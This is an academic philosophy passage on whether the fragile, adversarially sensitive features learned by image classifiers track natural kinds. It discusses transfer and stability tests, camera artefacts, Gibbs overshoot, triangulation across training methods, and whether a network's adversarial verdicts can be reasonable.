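Passing the transfer and stability tests is stronger evidence that a learned feature tracks the kind named by its label when features that don't track it rarely pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one learned feature in five tracks its kind. If 60% of these features pass both tests and 20% of the others do, a feature that passes has a 43% chance of tracking its kind. But if the new datasets share most of the training data's peculiarities, perhaps 50% of the other features pass too, and the chance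 falls to 23%, barely above the 20% before testing.

The first premise holds on most accounts of natural kinds, but the second needs a qualification. If kinds are clusters of properties, as Boyd argues, a member can lack some of the typical properties, and a picture may not show others. A feature that responds to breeding plumage may track a species well in spring photographs but fail in winter ones. A failure to transfer is therefore only weak evidence that a feature doesn't track a kind.

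### Patterns that cameras add everywhere

Freiesleben counts the success of transfer learning as evidence that networks learn general and reliable concepts. He is right that a network whose features were all specific to one dataset would be of little use on another. But a pattern can also transfer because the datasets share a source of error.

Most digital cameras measure only one colour at each point of the sensor and estimate the other two from neighbouring points. Software then usually sharpens and compresses the picture. These steps leave traces in photographs from many different collections. A trace that was the same in every picture couldn't help a network tell herons from sparrows. Traces that depend on both the camera and the subject are more worrying. Sharpening, for instance, adds a thin halo along high-contrast edges, such as the outline of a white egret against dark water. The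 halo contains information about the bird's outline but isn't part of the bird. A feature that relied on it could work on many collections of photographs and fail on paintings.

It is unclear how much real networks depend on such traces. The possibility still limits what a transfer test can show, because adding photographs from similar cameras doesn't make the test harder for features based on these traces. Photographers' habits raise the same problem. Networks did well on many photographs of upright chairs but worse on ObjectNet, which includes chairs lying on their backs.

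### Imperceptible changes and the marks of a kind

The third premise depends on whose perception counts. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor, while most people have three. Buckner argues that plumage that looks dull to us may stand out to such a bird and matter greatly in a mating display. The crowns of male and female blue tits, for example, look much alike to people but reflect ultraviolet light differently. A change to the crown that people can't see could therefore remove a real difference between the sexes.

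The example shows that a real property can be invisible to people, but it doesn't show that the fragile features in image networks are such properties. Ordinary cameras record almost no ultraviolet light, so the ultraviolet difference is missing from their pictures. Faint feather texture is a closer parallel, because a camera can record it even if nobody notices. Experiments would have to determine whether a network's fragile features measure such texture or something else.

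Even with a fixed observer, the premise rests on a confusion between the object and the evidence for it. Perturbing a photograph of a heron does not change what the bird is, but it may remove the marks in the image that identified it as a heron.

Genetic identification has the same weakness. Biologists can often identify a bird's species from a stretch of about 650 letters of its DNA, in which related species may differ by only a few per cent. Someone who altered the right letters in the laboratory's file could make one species look like another, and few people reading the file would notice. The bird itself would be unchanged, and the DNA sequence would still be an excellent guide to its species in unaltered files. A feature can therefore track a kind very well and still fail a test of stability under worst-case changes.

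The premise is more plausible for marks that take up much of the picture, such as body shape, because a change that removed them would usually be large enough to see. Failing a stability test is therefore evidence that a feature doesn't track such large marks, but it provides little evidence about whether the feature tracks faint ones.

### Stable with respect to which changes

The fourth premise, that some features pass both tests, is incomplete until someone specifies the tests. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, offer a definition of robustness that covers both transfer and stability. Something is robust only relative to something else that might change. They call the thing that should stay the same the target T, and the thing that changes the modifier M. One must also specify the domain D_M, which here means the range of changes to consider, and the tolerance α,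 which is the largest acceptable effect on the target. The target is robust if

$$d\big(T,\;T\mid do(M=m)\big)\le\alpha\quad\text{for every }m\in D_M$$

Here do(M = m) means that someone sets the modifier to m, and d measures how much the target changes as a result. Applied to a linear probe that recognises waterbirds, the definition could give these two tests:

| | Transfer | Stability |
|---|---|---|
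| Target | The probe's accuracy | The probe's accuracy |
| Modifier | The source of the pictures | The pixel values |
| Range of changes | Museum photographs and sketches | Every change of up to 4/255 per value |
| Tolerance | A loss of 5 points | A loss of 5 points |

Freiesleben and Grote say that demanding robustness to every possible change makes little sense, because any model does badly on some distribution of data. So nobody can show that a feature transfers to every distribution. They list new cameras and different lighting among the changes that can alter a model's performance in practice, so researchers who claim that a feature transfers should say whether they tested it under these changes.

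Under the worst-case definition of robustness, a feature is non-robust if it fails under any change in the allowed range, however unlikely. That suits safety tests, but it is a strict standard for natural kinds. Boyd's clusters allow exceptions, and a grouping that supports correct predictions in 99 cases out of 100 is still very useful. An average over likely changes may be a better measure than the worst case of whether a feature tracks such a cluster.

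Few experiments have tested the same individual feature for both transfer and stability. Researchers have mostly tested networks and layers, and a layer can pass because of only some of its features. Salman and colleagues found that whole representations from robust models often transferred well, but Nern and colleagues found that the stability of such representations may not carry over to a new dataset. Some features probably pass both tests for some ranges of change, and body shape is a likely example.

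### Signal, noise and artefacts

Buckner argues that non-robust features may be artefacts, which arise from an interaction between the data and the processing method but can be as useful for prediction as real properties of objects. Buckner thinks the debate has relied on too simple a choice between memorised noise and real properties. Early researchers suspected that the features were noise. Ilyas and colleagues then showed that they help classify new pictures, which seemed to suggest that they were real properties.

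One of his examples is lens flare, the streaks and discs that appear when bright light scatters inside a camera lens. A flare indicates the position and strength of a light source, but the streaks and discs are not objects in the scene. Their shape depends as much on the lens as on the light. Photographers aren't misled because they know what causes the flare.

He also discusses the Gibbs overshoot, which has an exact mathematical form. Take a signal that jumps from −1 to +1 at x = 0 and stays there until x = π. One can approximate it by adding up N smooth waves:

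$$S_N(x)=\frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}$$

Just after the jump, the sum rises above the true value of 1. With 5 waves, it peaks at about 1.18 when x is 0.31, and with 125 waves, it peaks at about the same height when x is 0.013. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without making it much lower. The overshoot is therefore an excellent guide to where the signal jumps, though it is misleading about the signal's height there.

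Whether an artefact is useful depends on what someone uses it for. Buckner notes that one common definition calls artefacts undesired effects of processing, which makes the category depend on people's purposes. J. J. Abrams deliberately filled his first *Star Trek* film with lens flares, but a viewer who took one for a weapon's beam would still be wrong about the scene. It seems better to define artefacts by their origin and to ask separately whether they are useful. Otherwise a compression trace would stop being an artefact as soon as an investigator wanted to use it to identify the camera.

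The fragile features of image networks could include both artefacts and real properties. Buckner suggests three ways to tell them apart: classifying the features and finding their causes, checking whether different methods find the same ones, and intervening to see what changes.

### Finding the causes of fragile features

Buckner hopes that researchers can trace fragile features to particular design choices, as they did with the checkerboard pattern that some early image generators left in their pictures. They found that the pattern came from the step size in one of the network's operations, which interacted with properties of the data, and they could then reduce it.

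He starts from Goh's two types of feature, ensembles and containments. He would keep ensembles but discard containments, because a more stable feature could always replace a containment. He describes an ensemble as robust once its parts are combined, but Goh presented ensembles as useful features that remain fragile. More importantly, Goh's two types describe how a feature is built, not where it comes from. A sum of many faint patterns could measure either feather texture or compression traces.

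In later experiments, Hwang and colleagues found evidence that many fragile features depend on the training method, and Crawford and colleagues were able to separate faults in one network from patterns that several networks share. But neither experiment shows whether a shared pattern comes from the objects or the cameras.

### Agreement between different methods

Buckner proposes training networks with many different methods on the same data, because a feature that keeps appearing is less likely to be an artefact of one method. This resembles triangulation in sociology, where researchers often can't fully trust any single survey method, so they ask the same question in several ways and put more trust in answers that recur. Buckner admits that researchers may not know what to vary if they don't know which design choices produce which features.

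Freiesleben and Grote describe a similar method for mathematical models, in which scientists collect varied models that predict the same result, look for something the models share, and ask whether it corresponds to a cause in the world. For example, the role of greenhouse gases in many different climate models supports the view that these gases contribute to warming. Machine-learning researchers usually test one model on varied data instead. Freiesleben and Grote also mention the philosopher Jonah Schupbach's criticism that there is no satisfactory formal account of how diverse a set of methods is. Without one, it is hard to say how much weight to give the agreement of ten networks.

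Non-robust features transfer between architectures much better than between learning paradigms, so their results on this test are mixed. This suggests that many of them are products of a training method, as Buckner suspected they might be.

Triangulation can lead us to accept artefacts or reject real features, though. Ten kinds of network trained on the same photographs are all exposed to the same camera artefacts, so comparing the networks can't reveal them. A feature that only one method finds may also be real. For example, the crowns of blue tits differ in a way that only a camera that records ultraviolet light can detect, so the **failure** of a hundred ordinary cameras to find the difference is no evidence against it.

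### Intervening on the object and the camera

Buckner's last proposal suggests that a feature is more likely to be real if intervening on it has predictable effects on other things. He illustrates this with his own experience. When he cycled through a particular forest in Germany on sunny days, the flickering light gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had no other auras during his time in Germany, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest. But taking medicine to remove the aura would not have changed the trees.

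Taken literally, this test would exclude many good marks of natural kinds. Dyeing a heron's feathers doesn't change its species, because plumage is an effect of the causes that make it a heron. The dye might affect the bird's chances of finding a mate, but that causal power isn't why plumage helps to identify the species. Buckner himself says that requiring successful intervention in every case may be too strict, and that some sciences may accept a pattern that holds across many situations.

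For image features, it would be more informative to intervene on their possible sources. An experimenter could photograph the same birds with different cameras, then photograph other species with the original camera, keeping the light and the pose as similar as possible. Different types of feature should then behave differently:

| What the feature measures | Same birds, new camera | New species, same camera |
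|---|---|---|
| Real feather texture | Stays much the same | Changes |
| Compression grid | Changes | Stays much the same |
| Sharpening halo around the outline | Changes | Changes |

Both interventions change the halo because it comes from an interaction between the bird and the camera, as Buckner's artefacts do. The relabelling experiments on non-robust features did not include this kind of comparison, so they show that a pattern is useful but not what produced it. The background swaps in Waterbirds and ImageNet-9 are closer to such a comparison, but they don't change the camera. An equivalent test for the tissue slides that Mouton and colleagues used would be to stain and scan samples of the same tissue in two laboratories.

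Freiesleben and Grote agree with Buckner that the problem is to separate legitimate features that people can't understand from illegitimate ones, and causes from mere associations. They consider both tasks extremely hard and see no direct way to turn them into a defence against attacks. Richens and Everitt's theorem explains part of the difficulty, because photographs from a single domain generally don't show what causes what.

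### Real features that nobody understands

If a fragile feature passes all these tests, scientists would have a real pattern that they could use but perhaps not understand. Boge (2024) analyses this situation in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from the people around him. A network that relies on spurious features resembles the real Hans, but Boge worries about a network that succeeds because it has found something important that its users can't recognise.

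Boge uses the term "functional concept proxy" for a part of a network that sometimes gives it abilities like those that concepts give people. A proxy for "heron" might support correct predictions about pictures without being connected to anything else a person knows about herons, such as that they lay eggs. The claim that a network has a proxy is weaker than the claim that it has the concept, and it fits the evidence better, because accuracy on new pictures tests only some of the predictions that a concept supports.

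Buckner responds to the worry about understanding by arguing that being easy to grasp is only one virtue of a good explanation. Others are being precise, accurate, insensitive to background conditions and well connected to other theories. In his speculative example, if chemists could use a network's obscure patterns to make a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that the patterns weren't artefacts, even if nobody found them intuitive. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* argues, less optimistically, that the conditions under which deep networks give people explanatory understanding are difficult to satisfy on any of the main theories of explanation. The two positions are compatible, because a pattern can track a real kind and be useful for control without giving anyone much understanding.

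### Whether the network may be right

If some fragile features are real, a network that relies on them may not always be making a mistake. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that a network may sometimes classify an adversarial image correctly. He thinks critics exaggerate human ability when they compare networks with people.

Buckner's first reason concerns meaningless patterns that networks label as objects. An inkblot can look like a duck even though nobody thinks it is one. A network that must choose a label from a list cannot indicate the difference between resembling a duck and being one, so "duck" may accurately describe what the blot resembles. The evidence for this is weaker than Buckner assumed. He relied on Zhou and Firestone's experiments, but Dujmović and colleagues found much less agreement between people and networks when the alternative labels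 were well chosen.

The other reason applies to altered photographs. Ilyas and colleagues found that the features behind many of these errors predict well in natural images. People may ignore them only because their eyes or minds can't detect them. In his earlier paper, Buckner adds that there is usually no fact about what an artificially generated image really shows.

That may be true of a pattern created from nothing, but it is much less plausible for the panda picture. Light from a panda reached a camera, and someone later changed the pixel values slightly. If the question is which animal stood in front of the camera, "gibbon" is the wrong answer. Freiesleben argues, though not in response to Buckner, that the animal's shape should count for more even if the network classifies the fur's texture as a gibbon's. Buckner mentions a similar concern in a footnote, crediting a reviewer with the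 suggestion that such errors may come from a tendency to ignore structural relations that are obvious to people.

The model of Tsipras and colleagues allows a more precise defence of the network. Take the ambiguous input in that model, where the strong feature, which is right for 95% of birds, indicates a land bird and the weak ones indicate a waterbird. It is either an untouched waterbird or an altered land bird. If an attacker has tampered with a proportion r of all inputs, the odds are

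$$\frac{P(\text{land bird})}{P(\text{waterbird})}\approx\frac{0.95\,r}{0.05\,(1-r)}$$

The two answers are equally likely when r is 5%. If attackers alter only 1% of inputs, "waterbird" is right about 84% of the time, so it is the reasonable answer even though it is wrong for every altered picture. If they alter 20%, "land bird" is right about 83% of the time. A network that relies on fragile features can therefore give reasonable answers for the pictures it normally receives and still be wrong about a particular panda. This supports the claim that the verdict may be reasonable, which is weaker than Buckner's claim, and only where tampering is rare. Buckner accepts that adversarial images remain a practical security threat, and an attacker who knows that a system relies on such features has good reason to tamper often.
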